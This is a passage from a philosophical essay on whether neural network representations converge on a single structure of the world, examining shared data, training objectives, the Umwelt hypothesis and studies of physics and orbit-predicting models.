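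A realist, who holds that the world has a structure for learners to find, can reasonably reply that networks that favour simple solutions often do well on examples they did not see in training, and that this success needs explaining. If people had tried grue-like concepts with earlier dates, such as 2000 or 2010, each would have failed when its date passed, while "green" went on working. There is also a physical difference, since a detector for green only has to respond to light, while a detector for grue also needs a clock. If a starting vocabulary had nothing to do with the world, its long record of successful prediction would be a remarkable coincidence.

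A doubt that applies to all prediction gives pluralists no special reason to reject the convergence argument. Goodman could raise such a doubt by answering that the record so far fits equally well with the claim that our vocabulary works only until 2050.

Developers keep the architectures and training methods that do well on tasks people care about, so the biases of successful models may suit those tasks without suiting every way of dealing with the world. Mahner and colleagues compared nine vision models before and after further training to match human similarity judgements. The models' average universality rose from 0.203 to 0.258, and eight of the nine became more like the rest of the collection of models. A realist could explain this by saying that people and networks both track real kinds of object, but it would also be expected if the collection already leans towards human interests.

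The realist's reply also doesn't account for biases that make no difference to prediction. Two networks with identical outputs can still differ in whether they place the dog closer to the cat or to the wolf. Since they succeed and fail on the same examples, success can't explain why training produces one rather than the other, or justify treating its internal arrangement as the right one. Good generalisation is therefore much better evidence that networks have found the right predictions than the right similarities.

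### Varying the design while holding the data fixed

Researchers could test how much agreement comes from architecture and training objective by training different networks on the same data. They might combine several architectures with several objectives, such as classifying images, reconstructing hidden patches and matching altered copies, and train each combination from several random starts. They could then compare pairs of networks that share both architecture and objective, only one, or neither. If architecture drives the agreement, networks with different architectures should agree much less. If networks that share neither agree almost as much as networks that share both, neither factor can explain most of the agreement. The networks would need to be about equally capable, since a poor network may differ from the others simply because it failed to learn.

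Parts of the vision study come close to this design. Mahner and colleagues compared 64 models trained to classify the same ImageNet pictures. The models included convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, as well as transformers and designs that use neither method. Architecture type accounted for an estimated 7% of the variation in universality. This effect was not statistically significant, and the data were compatible with anything from none to 29%.

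More importantly, this test compared how typical each group's dimensions were of the whole collection, not whether transformers agree more with each other than with convolutional networks. Mahner and colleagues did recalculate each model's score using only models from other classes of architecture. The new scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the old ones, so largely the same models came out as typical. But a correlation does not show how far the scores fell, which one would need to know to measure architecture's contribution.

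The training objective seems to matter more. The collection included 25 networks with the same architecture and training images, each trained for a different task, such as removing noise, estimating depth or classifying objects. Their average universality ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 across the types of task, well below the median of 0.22 for all 162 models. The type of task accounted for about 60% of the variation among these networks, and those that classified objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions. Among ten other networks that learned from ImageNet without labels, contrastive objectives led to higher universality than other objectives, but the group was too small for a reliable conclusion.

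Networks can therefore share an architecture and a dataset without learning the common dimensions. What they learn also depends on the training task, which people choose too. This supports the possibility that specialised networks have different conceptual schemes. It is weaker evidence about general-purpose networks, because a network that only removes noise can do so without distinguishing most kinds of object. Huh and colleagues could reply that a network trained on all 25 tasks at once would have to learn the common dimensions.

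Almost all of these networks also learned by gradient descent, so comparing them cannot reveal a bias they all get from it. Leutenegger's study included small networks that had learned by other rules, one of which adjusts connections according to the timing of the units' activity. The study compared these networks with brain recordings, not with each other, but it shows that researchers can vary the learning rule while keeping the architecture and data the same.

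The experiment could also vary the starting vocabulary. Ramidi and Scharp suggest training models on simulated worlds whose underlying structure is known in advance. Researchers could give some networks the ordinary coding of the inputs and others a grue-like coding that preserves all the information. Ziyin and Chuang's networks still aligned after the inputs were scrambled, but the scrambling was linear, and recoding "green" as "grue" is not. If non-linear networks still arrived at the same similarities, the agreement would be hard to attribute to a shared starting point. Researchers could also check whether those similarities match the structure they built into the simulation. They cannot do this with photographs and text, and even networks with nothing in common in their design would still be learning from material that people chose to record.

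## How much agreement comes from shared human data?

Suppose two people see a dog on a lawn, and one photographs it while the other describes it in a sentence. Ramidi and Scharp use a similar scene to explain how an image model and a text model could become aligned without any contact. The photograph goes into one model's training data and the sentence into the other's, so the models' similarity comes partly from the dog. It also comes from the two people, who both paid attention to the dog and ignored the lawn. The photographer kept the dog in focus, and the speaker made it the subject of the sentence. If people usually behave like this, both models will learn to separate dogs from most other things but will lump together many kinds of grass.

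The agreement between the models could come from the world or from the habits of the people who record it. The convergence argument works only if the world is the better explanation. The more likely the models were to agree because of those habits alone, the less their agreement supports that explanation.

### How a shared source weakens the evidence

One hypothesis is that the world has a single structure that capable learners can hardly avoid finding. Another is that equally capable learners could end up with different schemes. Suppose we initially consider these hypotheses equally likely, and that two models would agree with probability 0.9 if the first is true.

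If the models learned from unrelated data, agreement would be unlikely on the second hypothesis, with a probability of, say, 0.1. By Bayes' rule, agreement would then multiply the odds in favour of a single structure by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Even odds would become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

Now suppose that similar people collected both datasets and already sorted the world in one way. The models would probably learn to sort it that way even if other ways were available, so the probability of agreement under the second hypothesis might be 0.8. Agreement then multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and the probability of a single structure rises from 50% to about 53%.

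| Data | Chance of agreement if there is one structure | Chance of agreement if plural schemes are possible | Probability of one structure after agreement | Probability of one structure after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| Shared | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |

More models help much only if they bring new data. If a third model with its own unrelated data also agreed, it would multiply the odds by 9 again, to 81 to 1, or almost 99%. A third model with the same data as the first two would very likely agree with them on either hypothesis. If the probabilities of agreement are 0.98 and 0.97, its agreement raises the 52.9% to 53.2%.

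The last column of the table shows that when the data are shared, disagreement halves the odds in favour of a single structure, while agreement raises them by only an eighth. So disagreement may deserve more attention than agreement. Koepke and colleagues found that image and text models mostly choose different nearest neighbours in very large collections, even though people made both the pictures and the captions. This counts against a single structure if the captions contain the information the models would need to agree.

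I made these numbers up, of course, in the sense that any such illustration does: nobody has measured the 0.8.

The true figure could lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.8. Someone who thinks these two values are equally plausible should use their average, 0.45, and agreement then raises the probability of a single structure to 67%. Experiments that vary the data can show which end is more realistic.

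### What makes two sources independent

Philosophers of science discuss this problem under the name of robustness. William Wimsatt argued in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) that we have good reason to believe in something when several independent methods detect it, because they are unlikely to all go wrong in the same way. He also warned of pseudo-robustness, where methods that look different share a hidden assumption. In 1993, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober made a similar objection to the biologist Richard Levins, who trusted results that several simplified models of a population had in common. They argued that such a result may reflect something the models share rather than anything in nature. Agreement would establish the result only if we also knew that at least one of the models was true.

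Even if there is a right conceptual scheme, nobody knows whether any of today's neural networks has it, so the argument from convergence has to rely on the models being independent. Two models are independent if, under either hypothesis, learning how one arranges things does not change what we expect of the other.

How well a text model can check an image model depends on the error we are worried about. If we suspect a faulty lens, the text model is a good check, because a lens can distort photographs but not sentences. It is a much poorer check if we suspect that people overlook most kinds of grass, because they would do so both when taking photographs and when writing.

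### Experiments with overlapping data and tasks

One way to measure the effect of shared data is to train models that share more or less of it. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) studied dataset overlap and task overlap. Dataset overlap is the extent to which two models learn from the same examples. It is common among large models because their developers collect data from the same parts of the internet. Task overlap is the extent to which two models learn to do the same thing with their examples. According to Huh and colleagues' multitask scaling hypothesis, it is a cause of convergence. The similarity of the models' representations, measured with CKA, tended to rise with either kind of overlap, and combining the two had the strongest effect.

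The latest version of *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* covers networks from small classifiers to large language models, as well as diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It concludes, more cautiously, that both kinds of overlap are associated with greater similarity in many of the settings, but that the evidence is clear only for models that classify images or text. The trends are weaker for models that generate language.

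That exception matters because most comparisons with vision models use generative language models. Shared data may affect these models less. But two large samples of English have much the same statistics even if they share no sentences, so removing the overlap may change little about what the models learn.

The same point limits what any overlap experiment can show. Suppose researchers divide a million photographs from one website into two halves and train a model on each. The models share no examples, but the same community took all the photographs, with similar cameras and for similar reasons. If the alignment score is 0.60 for models trained on the same photographs and 0.50 for models trained on different halves, the shared examples account for the difference of 0.10. The remaining 0.50 could come from the world, from the habits of the website's users or from the design of the networks.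 The experiment therefore gives only a minimum for the contribution of shared human data, which could be much larger.

The effect of task overlap fits the multitask scaling hypothesis, but a pluralist can point out that people choose the tasks. If every laboratory trains its networks to distinguish breeds of dog and none trains them to distinguish kinds of lawn, the networks will treat the same differences as important, even if equally capable networks trained on other tasks would sort things differently.

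*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* also reports that more similar vision models are more vulnerable to the same adversarial attacks. In such an attack, someone alters an image slightly so that a model misclassifies it, and the attack transfers if a second model also misclassifies the altered image. Shared mistakes are often better evidence of a common source than shared successes. A teacher learns little if two pupils both write that Paris is the capital of France, but becomes suspicious if both write Lyon. Similarly, if two networks classify the same altered image of a dog as a goldfish, the dog itself doesn't explain their agreement.

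Shared mistakes don't prove shared quirks, though. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues that networks are often fooled because they rely on patterns that people cannot see but that do predict the right label in ordinary photographs. On that view, two networks that make the same mistake may have found the same predictive pattern in the photographs, but only further tests could show whether it belongs to the animals too.

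Human choices also enter through the datasets on which researchers compare the models. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested whether apparent convergence depends on the dataset by checking whether pairs of models that are similar on one dataset are also similar on another. They found that the training objective is a crucial factor. The pattern of similarity carried over better for vision models trained without labels than for those trained to classify images or match them with text. High similarity on one collection of photographs is therefore weak evidence of similarity on another, especially for models trained on human labels or captions.

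### How human senses and interests shape the data

People influence training data before anyone assembles a dataset. Ramidi and Scharp point out that ordinary colour photographs record light of about 380 to 780 nanometres, the range human eyes can detect. Lenses imitate the way we focus, most photographers hold the camera near eye level, and image compression discards details that people rarely notice. The usual sampling rates for sound recordings suit the range of human hearing, and stereo has two channels because we have two ears.

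This applies even to brain recordings, because researchers build scanners and electrodes to pick up the signals they consider relevant. Ramidi and Scharp also raise the possibility that the human brain organises very different inputs in similar ways, as suggested by blind people's use of visual areas to read Braille. If so, agreement between models of text, images and sound might reflect how the human brain organises whatever it receives, since people produced all three.

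Such a restriction could affect which flowers a model treats as similar. Some flowers that look plain yellow to us have a dark centre in ultraviolet light, which bees can see. An image model trained on ordinary photographs may place one of these close to a yellow flower without the dark centre, and a text model may do the same because people call both flowers yellow. Their agreement reflects something real about the flowers, but a model trained on ultraviolet photographs could separate the two and be just as accurate.

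A realist can reply that this is missing information and not a rival scheme. A network with access to both kinds of light could recover both ways of sorting the flowers, just as a model given the words "wolf" and "dog" can recover the category "canine". This is a good reply, and it means that human selection alone doesn't show that pluralism is possible. Showing that would require capable learners that still sorted the flowers differently when each had all the information. But the realist who makes this reply also concedes that agreement between models with the same gaps in their data cannot tell us what would happen once the gaps were filled.

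Ramidi and Scharp observe that "dragon" lies close to the words for serpents and monsters in both English and Portuguese, and that models also place pictures of dragons close to pictures of serpents and monsters. Since dragons don't exist, the models agree because the people who wrote the stories and drew the pictures shared a tradition. The models may well have correctly learned how people imagine dragons, and one could count that tradition as part of reality, but a learner with no access to human stories would have no reason to arrive at the same arrangement. This agreement therefore shows that human culture can align models across languages and modalities even when the objects they represent don't exist.

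### Could the shared cause be the world itself?

People may be selective in what they record, but they don't make up most of it. Ramidi and Scharp quote the computer scientist Anders Søgaard, who explains that people use words together largely because the things they refer to occur together in our experience. Someone who describes a hike will probably mention mountains, trails and camping, so those words end up close together in a language model. Photographs of hikes show the same things together for the same reason. The agreement between a language model and a model trained on photographs therefore ultimately comes from what occurs together on actual hikes.

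Smell provides some independent support. Ramidi and Scharp describe work by Kumar and colleagues, who compared the chemical features of thousands of odorous molecules with the words people use for them, such as "citrus" and "woody". Chemically similar molecules tended to have similar descriptions. A program given only the chemical features predicted the category of description with a score of about 0.7 to 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The descriptions follow chemical differences that exist whether or not anyone smells them, although the human nose also affects which molecules smell alike.

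This reply succeeds against the view that models merely learn human conventions. It does less to defend the convergence argument, because it barely changes the 0.8 in the probability example. Suppose our photographs and sentences are perfectly accurate but record only one of several equally accurate selections from the world. Models trained on them would agree and be right, but other learners could still have different schemes. The reply therefore gives us a reason to trust the scheme that models share, but not to think it is the only good one.

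*Reality and Practice* takes a position between these two. It accepts that models are converging and that kernels are a suitable way to measure this, but argues that the mathematics does not require a Platonic reality behind the data. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, it treats categories as useful compressions whose members have overlapping similarities but no single feature in common. Vision and language are connected because people look at things, talk about them and handle them, and the physical world limits what they can successfully do. On this account, the shared geometry is a feature of human practice at a particular time and should change as the practice changes.

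Researchers could test this by training language models on texts from different centuries and comparing how they arrange the same items. If practice determines the arrangement, the models should differ most about things that people came to treat differently, such as planets before and after Copernicus. If the world determines it more directly, the later models should still agree with the earlier ones about items whose treatment changed for social reasons alone. But early texts are scarce, and a model trained on very few of them might differ only because it is poor.

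### Separate languages

Training on different languages reduces shared text while keeping modern amounts of data. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which Lample and colleagues began with separate sets of word vectors for two languages and no dictionary. They adjusted a linear map from one set to the other until a neural network could no longer identify which language a vector came from. They then used the closest matches as a rough dictionary to improve the map. For English paired with Italian or Spanish, the resulting word-for-word translations matched or surpassed those of methods that had started with known translations.

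Artetxe and colleagues got a similar result for English and Finnish, two unrelated languages. They first matched words by their patterns of similarity to other words in the same language, then refined the match with a map that preserves distances. This should not have worked if alignment came only from shared sentences or related vocabularies.

The two sets of speakers still have a great deal in common, since people in Finland and Britain have the same kind of bodies, use many of the same machines and read news about many of the same events. The result raises our confidence that models can agree without training on the same text, but it does little to show whether that agreement comes from the structure of the world or from the interests of the people who live in it.

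Comparing different types of word would help show whether models agree because of the physical world or because of shared human culture. If the physical world explains the agreement, models trained on languages whose speakers have had little contact should still agree about animals, materials and the weather, even if they disagree about manners or law. If shared culture explains most of it, agreement should decline with cultural distance for words about animals as well as words about manners. A decline for words about animals would be hard to reconcile with the claim that capable learners must all arrive at the same concepts because of how the world is.

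### Satellites and other sensors

Satellites record whatever is below them, so no photographer chooses what their images show. Murugaboopathy and colleagues, whose work Ramidi and Scharp also summarise, compared Landsat satellite images of neighbourhoods with descriptions of the same neighbourhoods that a language model produced from memory. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions along which two sets of vectors correlate most strongly. After this step, the typical similarity between an image and its description was about 0.60, where 1 means their vectors point in the same direction.

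Satellite images are better evidence than captioned holiday photographs because nobody chose the view for its appeal. But the method searches for the directions that match best, so the representations may still disagree along the others. The researchers also predicted wealth, which affects both how a neighbourhood looks and what people write about it. The images alone explained about 63% of the variation in wealth. Adding the text raised this to about 77%, so the descriptions contained useful information that the model had not extracted from the images.

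Raugel and colleagues' experiment with satellite and microscope images likewise suggests that some agreement does not depend on typical human scenes. A stricter test would train one model on ordinary photographs and another on recordings made at random times by radar, heat and ultraviolet sensors in random locations, then compare how the two models arrange the same locations. If alignment grew as both models improved, human framing would be a poor explanation of the growth. If alignment stayed close to the level of untrained networks, either the sensors and cameras recorded different facts or the models organised the same facts differently. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by checking whether each model's vectors contain the information needed to reproduce the other's arrangement. If they do, the models organise the same information differently, which is much closer to what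 pluralists have in mind.

### Simulated worlds

*Convergent World Representations* (2026) describes a controlled study in which models learn to answer geometric questions about cities with known coordinates in a simulated world. Training on several tasks made the models' representations of the cities more alike, which partially supports Huh and colleagues' multitask scaling hypothesis. Here the common structure is the map, so the result shows that a shared world can produce convergence without human photographs or writing.

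The second half of the study introduced already trained models to invented cities in Atlantis and tested whether further training on one task would let them use those cities in other tasks. The similarity between two tasks' representations, measured by CKA, partly predicted whether this worked. But some tasks, which the study calls divergent, made it harder for the models to fit the new cities into their existing map, even though the models had already learned many tasks. So adding tasks does not always push a model towards one common representation, and the effect can depend on which tasks are added.

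The simulation also settles in advance how the world is divided into things, which is in dispute outside it. The researchers decided that the world contains cities and that each has a position, so all the models worked with the same list of items, as in Huh and colleagues' proof. A model could not discover that the world is better divided into regions or trade routes, because nothing in the data would reward it for doing so.

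Researchers could test how much agreement comes from shared human data by simulating both the world and the people who record it. One simulated recorder might note which animals live in houses, and another which animals can interbreed, with both having access to all the facts. Two models could learn about the same world from different recorders, while two others learn about different worlds from the same recorder. If the first pair agreed more than the second, and its agreement increased with model size, the world would better explain the agreement. If the second pair agreed more, the recorder's habits would be enough to align models even when their data came from different worlds.

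## Are the remaining differences errors or different ways of representing?

Shared designs and shared data explain some of the agreement between models, but models also disagree a good deal. In a large collection, for example, a picture and its caption rarely have the same closest neighbours. If there is one best representation of the world, such differences are errors. Weak models should make many of them, each in its own way, and the errors should shrink as models improve. If a good representation instead depends on a system's senses, tasks and resources, some of the differences should be regular and useful, and should remain even between very capable systems.

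### What noise does to alignment

In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) study a case built to have a single right answer. A "teacher" turns each input, a list of d numbers, into an output by taking a fixed weighted sum and adding random noise. Two small linear networks, the "students", each learn from their own n examples. Any difference between the students must come from the noise or from having too few examples.

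Under some simplifying assumptions, the correlation ρ between what the two students learn depends on only two things. One is the signal-to-noise ratio s, and the other is α = n/d, the number of examples per input dimension:

ρ = s / (s + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1

ρ = αs / (s + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1

Cleaner data always brings the students closer together, but more data can push them further apart. With s = 1, the correlation is 0.17 at α = 0.5, falls to 0.08 at α = 0.9, and then rises to 0.50 at α = 2 and 0.91 at α = 11. The correlation dips near α = 1 because each student has just enough freedom to fit every example exactly, including the noise, and the noise differs between the two students. Umar and Laio found the same dip in non-linear networks and on real classification tasks.

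So a fall in alignment as data grows may be noise that still more data would remove, and is not by itself a sign of rival representations. Umar and Laio also found that networks that generalise better are not always more aligned, so a rising test score does not reliably indicate convergence.

It is less clear whether the differences between real models are noise. In a study of vision models by Mahner and colleagues, people could see no pattern in most of the dimensions specific to one model, as one would expect of noise. But these dimensions contributed as much to a model's similarity table as the widely shared ones did, so they are not a minor part of it. Across all 8,100 dimensions, the correlation between universality and contribution was 0.01.

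A dimension with no visible pattern may still follow one, since networks can use patterns in photographs that people cannot see. Retraining each network from new random weights would help test this. If a dimension came back every time, and removing it made the network worse at its task, it would be hard to dismiss as noise.

### The Umwelt representation hypothesis

Koepke and colleagues suggest that vision and language models have overlapping *Umwelten*, or perceptual worlds. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, use the idea to explain alignment in general. They hold that a system's representations depend on the part of reality it can sense, understand and act on. That part depends on an animal's senses, body, goals, energy supply and surroundings, or on a neural network's architecture, training data and objective.

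On this view, systems align only where their constraints overlap, so the hypothesis predicts that some systems will share some representations. It also implies that a less detailed representation can be better. Bosch and colleagues note that we would need a brain about ten times as large to process everything in view as sharply as we process the centre. An animal can detect an approaching predator from a blurred shape, and a sharper image might come too late.

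*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) gives an example of how a constraint can select among representations that serve a task equally well. It studies linear networks that compute the same function but represent their inputs differently. Making the networks robust to noise in their weights makes the representations more alike, because it favours those that contain only what the task needs. Robustness to noise in the inputs does not have this effect. Since synapses fluctuate, a brain may be under a pressure that is absent in a digital network with fixed weights.

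Bosch and colleagues draw their evidence from comparisons among species, among people and among artificial networks. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor where humans have three, and the Bogong moth has visual neurons that serve as a star compass. Learning to read and playing a lot of Pokémon in childhood each seem to produce a new specialised area in the brain. Vision models typically rely more on texture than people do, and two networks can differ consistently because they have different depths, tasks or random starting weights.

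This is good evidence that many differences are regular, but regular differences need not be useful. Two networks that differ only in their starting weights may each be consistent, yet neither arrangement suits its network better than the other would. A universalist, who thinks that all capable systems approach one best representation, can count this as noise that training failed to remove, and can call the reliance on texture a fault. The moth's compass is clearly useful, but the moth picks up information that we do not, so a universalist can say that moth and human each have part of the same picture.

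Bosch and colleagues also concede that some representations may be universal. Sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all reveal a solid object blocking an animal's path, so perhaps every animal represents such objects. Bosch and colleagues deny only that universal representations are common, and that they arise because every system is heading for one optimum.

This concession is sensible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. Photoreceptors evolved several times independently, which Bosch and colleagues attribute to constraints that overlap "on a deeper structural level". If one can always find such an overlap afterwards, no amount of alignment would count against the hypothesis. To test it, they propose training models on much more varied constraints, including smell and echolocation, and mapping which ones cluster together. If a model built around a bat's senses turned out to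 be as close to present models as those are to one another, the result would strongly support universalism.

The universalist's most natural reply is that the differences exist only because every system is limited. A bee with far more brain capacity and data might end up representing the world as we would with the same advantages. Bosch and colleagues answer that the bee would still have a bee's body and needs, so it would not acquire human representations. They allow that one enormous model might contain every *Umwelt*, but they predict that it would need some mechanism for selecting what matters at a given moment, so only parts of it would resemble any particular animal. They add that neither possibility helps explain the differences between actual species.

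That last point is fair in neuroscience, but possible pluralism is a claim about what very capable systems could be like, so the enormous model matters here. If it could hold every *Umwelt* at once, a universalist would say the *Umwelten* were parts of a single representation all along. A pluralist could answer that the selection mechanism would still have to determine, for example, whether the model reasons about a dog as a pet or as a canine. Two such models could store the same information and still reason differently.

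### When a difference is one of scheme

A low alignment score cannot show that two models have different conceptual schemes. The case would be better if the models recognised different kinds of thing, drew different inferences from a thing's belonging to one of those kinds, were equally successful, and still differed in these ways after more training.

Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers clearly meet the first two conditions, and for a while they met the third. But the difference disappeared as evidence accumulated.

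If two models sort things into different kinds and draw different inferences, that is enough for actual pluralism, even if one model is much weaker than the other. For possible pluralism, it matters whether the models are equally successful and whether their differences persist, because a universalist expects weak models to differ and training to remove the differences.

### Scientific models of matter

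Models that predict the behaviour of molecules and materials are a good place to look for universal representations, because the same physics governs everything they describe. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*. Some take in a molecule as a string of letters, some take in the positions of its atoms, and some work on proteins.

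For materials like those in their training data, the models behaved much as a universalist would predict. The more accurately a model predicted a material's energy, the more closely it matched the best model. Weak models differed from the best model and from one another. Models of strings and models of atomic positions also agreed about small molecules, and their agreement scores were higher than the best scores between language and vision models.

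The pattern changed when the researchers tested the models on larger molecules, unlike the materials most of the atomic models had trained on. Nearly all the models did poorly, yet their representations became more alike on measures of overall arrangement. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models had collapsed onto a representation that left out much of the relevant chemistry. Models can therefore agree closely because they miss the same information, and only an independent test of their predictions can distinguish this from shared success.

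Even the agreement on familiar materials depended heavily on training data. Models with different architectures but the same training set were more alike than models with the same architecture but different training sets. On unfamiliar molecules, models grouped by architecture instead. The other models may therefore converge toward the best one partly because they learned from the same simulations.

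One possible exception to the convergence is MACE-OFF, which predicted the energies of small molecules well but aligned only weakly with the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it is stuck in a local optimum, a solution that small adjustments cannot improve although better ones exist elsewhere. Their evidence is that another model, Orb V3, does much better on a more varied set of molecules. If they are right, MACE-OFF fails the condition of equal success. It was also trained on a different dataset, whose energies came from a different approximation to quantum mechanics, and that may be enough to explain the weak alignment. The comparison does not identify any kinds of molecule that MACE-OFF groups differently, so it does not test whether the model has a different scheme.

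### Models that predict the results of actions

A world model predicts how an environment will change after an action. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) built several for five simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze, pushing an object and moving a rope. Each model had a fixed vision network, which turned camera images into vectors, and a predictor, which learned to forecast the next vectors. The predictors all had the same design, but the vision networks differed. Six were transformers from the DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE families, and one was a ResNet, an older kind of network.

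The researchers used the predictor based on the smallest DINOv2, which planned best overall, as their reference and measured how many nearest neighbours the other predictors shared with it. The SigLIP and MAE predictors became more similar to it during training on most tasks. Alignment usually fell when the images' vectors entered a barely trained predictor and often rose again as the predictor learned, so the similarity did not come only from the vision networks. This is some evidence that a shared task can produce shared structure.

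After training about five times as long, the ResNet predictor was still the least aligned on three of the tasks, and the other models' alignment did not rise steadily either. The ResNet predictor's persistent difference is weak evidence that it represents the scene in a different way rather than making errors. Its vision network was fixed, so if that network discarded something about the scene, further training could not recover it. The ResNet model was also much worse on some tasks, succeeding in 26% of attempts at pushing an object, against 90% for the reference model.

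In the maze, the ResNet model succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than the three larger DINOv2 models, at 72% to 74%. Yet those three were the most similar to the reference, and ResNet was the least. Models can evidently do a task about equally well with quite different neighbourhoods. Nobody has tested whether the ResNet model divides the maze into different kinds of place, or would draw different conclusions if a wall moved.

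Li and colleagues also used small adapters to stitch the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another. In the maze, every combination succeeded at least 72% of the time. In a harder task with a wall, DINOv2 followed by SigLIP succeeded 62% of the time, but MAE followed by DINOv2 succeeded only 2% of the time, and MAE followed by SigLIP never succeeded.

Li and colleagues explain this by saying that MAE is a weaker planner in this task and that an adapter cannot supply missing information. That can't be the whole explanation. The complete MAE model succeeded 56% of the time in the main comparison, so its early layers must contain much of what its own later layers need. Either the adapters were too simple, or MAE organises the information in a way that the other models cannot easily use. The second possibility would be closer to a difference of scheme, and testing a larger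 adapter could help to decide between them.

### Two formulations of mechanics

Physics offers clearer candidates for rival schemes, because we already know some of the alternatives. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, trained many copies of a network on simple mechanical systems, varying only the random starting weights. Each network had to predict acceleration from a position x and a velocity y. It learned a function S for each system and one rule, shared by all systems, for deriving acceleration from S. The rule could combine 172 expressions built from x, y and the derivatives of S.

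The possibilities included two textbook formulations. In the Hamiltonian formulation, S is the kinetic energy plus the potential energy, and the acceleration is −S_x, where S_x is the rate at which S changes with position. In the Lagrangian formulation, S is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, and the acceleration is (S_x − S_xy·y)/S_yy, where the double subscripts mark second derivatives.

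For a unit mass on a spring, the kinetic energy is ½y² and the potential energy is ½x². The Hamiltonian S is ½y² + ½x², so S_x = x and the acceleration is −x. The Lagrangian S is ½y² − ½x², so S_x = −x, S_yy = 1 and S_xy = 0, and the acceleration is again −x. The two functions differ, but no observation of the spring could favour one over the other.

When the networks were trained on only the spring or the pendulum, over 90% of them learned something closer to the Hamiltonian. As Fu and colleagues added gravity and then relativistic systems, the networks shifted towards the Lagrangian. Some networks that had done well on the spring failed on the pendulum or on gravity. Others failed on an early system but recovered after training on harder ones.

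Fu and colleagues conclude that two AI scientists agree, with some caveats. Networks that differ only in their starting weights are hardly independent scientists. The choice of coordinates also favours the Lagrangian, because Hamilton's equations need momentum, and velocity cannot replace it in the relativistic systems. This does not obviously explain why the shift began with gravity, where velocity could still have replaced momentum.

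Even a lasting split would have been weak evidence for different schemes. In ordinary mechanics, physicists can convert a Hamiltonian description into a Lagrangian one and back, so the networks would have used different quantities to predict the same motions.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on planetary orbits from ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in new systems. To find out whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, the researchers gave it a little further training on related tasks and looked at how it generalised.

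The model generalised badly. After it was trained to predict the force on a planet, it behaved as if a different law of gravity held in each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the best-fitting formula made the force depend on a cosine of a cosine of one body's mass and not on distance. A simpler learner given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

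The transformer's inferences differ from a Newtonian's, but they do not cohere, and a conceptual scheme has to connect its concepts in some stable way. A pluralist might object that the test was unfair, because a Ptolemaic astronomer asked about gravitational forces would also give nonsensical answers, despite having a good scheme for other purposes. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only test for a world model that someone has specified in advance.

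They did find an alternative in the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves, then trained one of them to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong but still got the set of legal next moves exactly right. Further tests suggested that the networks tended to treat different positions as alike if they allowed the same moves.

This way of classifying positions is regular and useful, but it differs from ours only in being coarser, like using "canine" for both dogs and wolves. It also works less well on tasks that need the rest of the board, such as judging which player has more pieces. Networks that tracked the board more faithfully adapted better to such tasks. The difference therefore reflects the narrowness of the original task, as Bosch and colleagues would expect, and it fails the condition of equal success once the tasks become broader.

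### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit model's failure to how its inputs were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a starting vector unrelated to the others, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used the coordinates themselves as inputs, and added noise to the past positions during training to make long predictions more stable.

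The test measured how well a linear formula could recover physical quantities from the network's activations, where a score of 1 means perfect recovery. The result depended on how many past positions the network could use.

| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With two positions, the network encoded the force almost perfectly, as Newton's theory would suggest. With a hundred, it encoded the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse, which is how Kepler described an orbit. Of these cases, this comes closest to two rival theories of the same data.

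Missing information doesn't fully explain this either. Two exact positions a known time apart give a planet's speed and direction. Because all the simulated planets orbited the same sun, this would in principle be enough to work out the whole ellipse. A network that can use a hundred positions has all the information it needs to calculate the force.

Each kind of network still encoded much of what the other specialised in, with scores of 0.9. And even if a formula recovers a quantity from a network's activations, the network may not use that quantity to make its predictions. The networks with more past positions also predicted better, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse method's greater resistance to noise.

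That is awkward for a universalist, because the more accurate network resembled Kepler's theory, while scientists regard Newton's as deeper. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this. Adding a second large planet would test the speculation, because the new planet's gravity would pull the first off its ellipse. If the Newtonian network predicted the new orbit accurately and the Keplerian one did not, their inferences would differ, but they would no longer be equally successful.

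Newton's relation to Kepler suggests another reason for caution. Newton could derive Kepler's ellipses from his laws of motion and gravity, and also explain things that Kepler's geometry left out. So someone who accepts Newton's theory can still use ellipses to describe a single planet's path, whereas a Copernican can no longer count the Sun as a planet.

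## Does similar geometry mean the same concepts?

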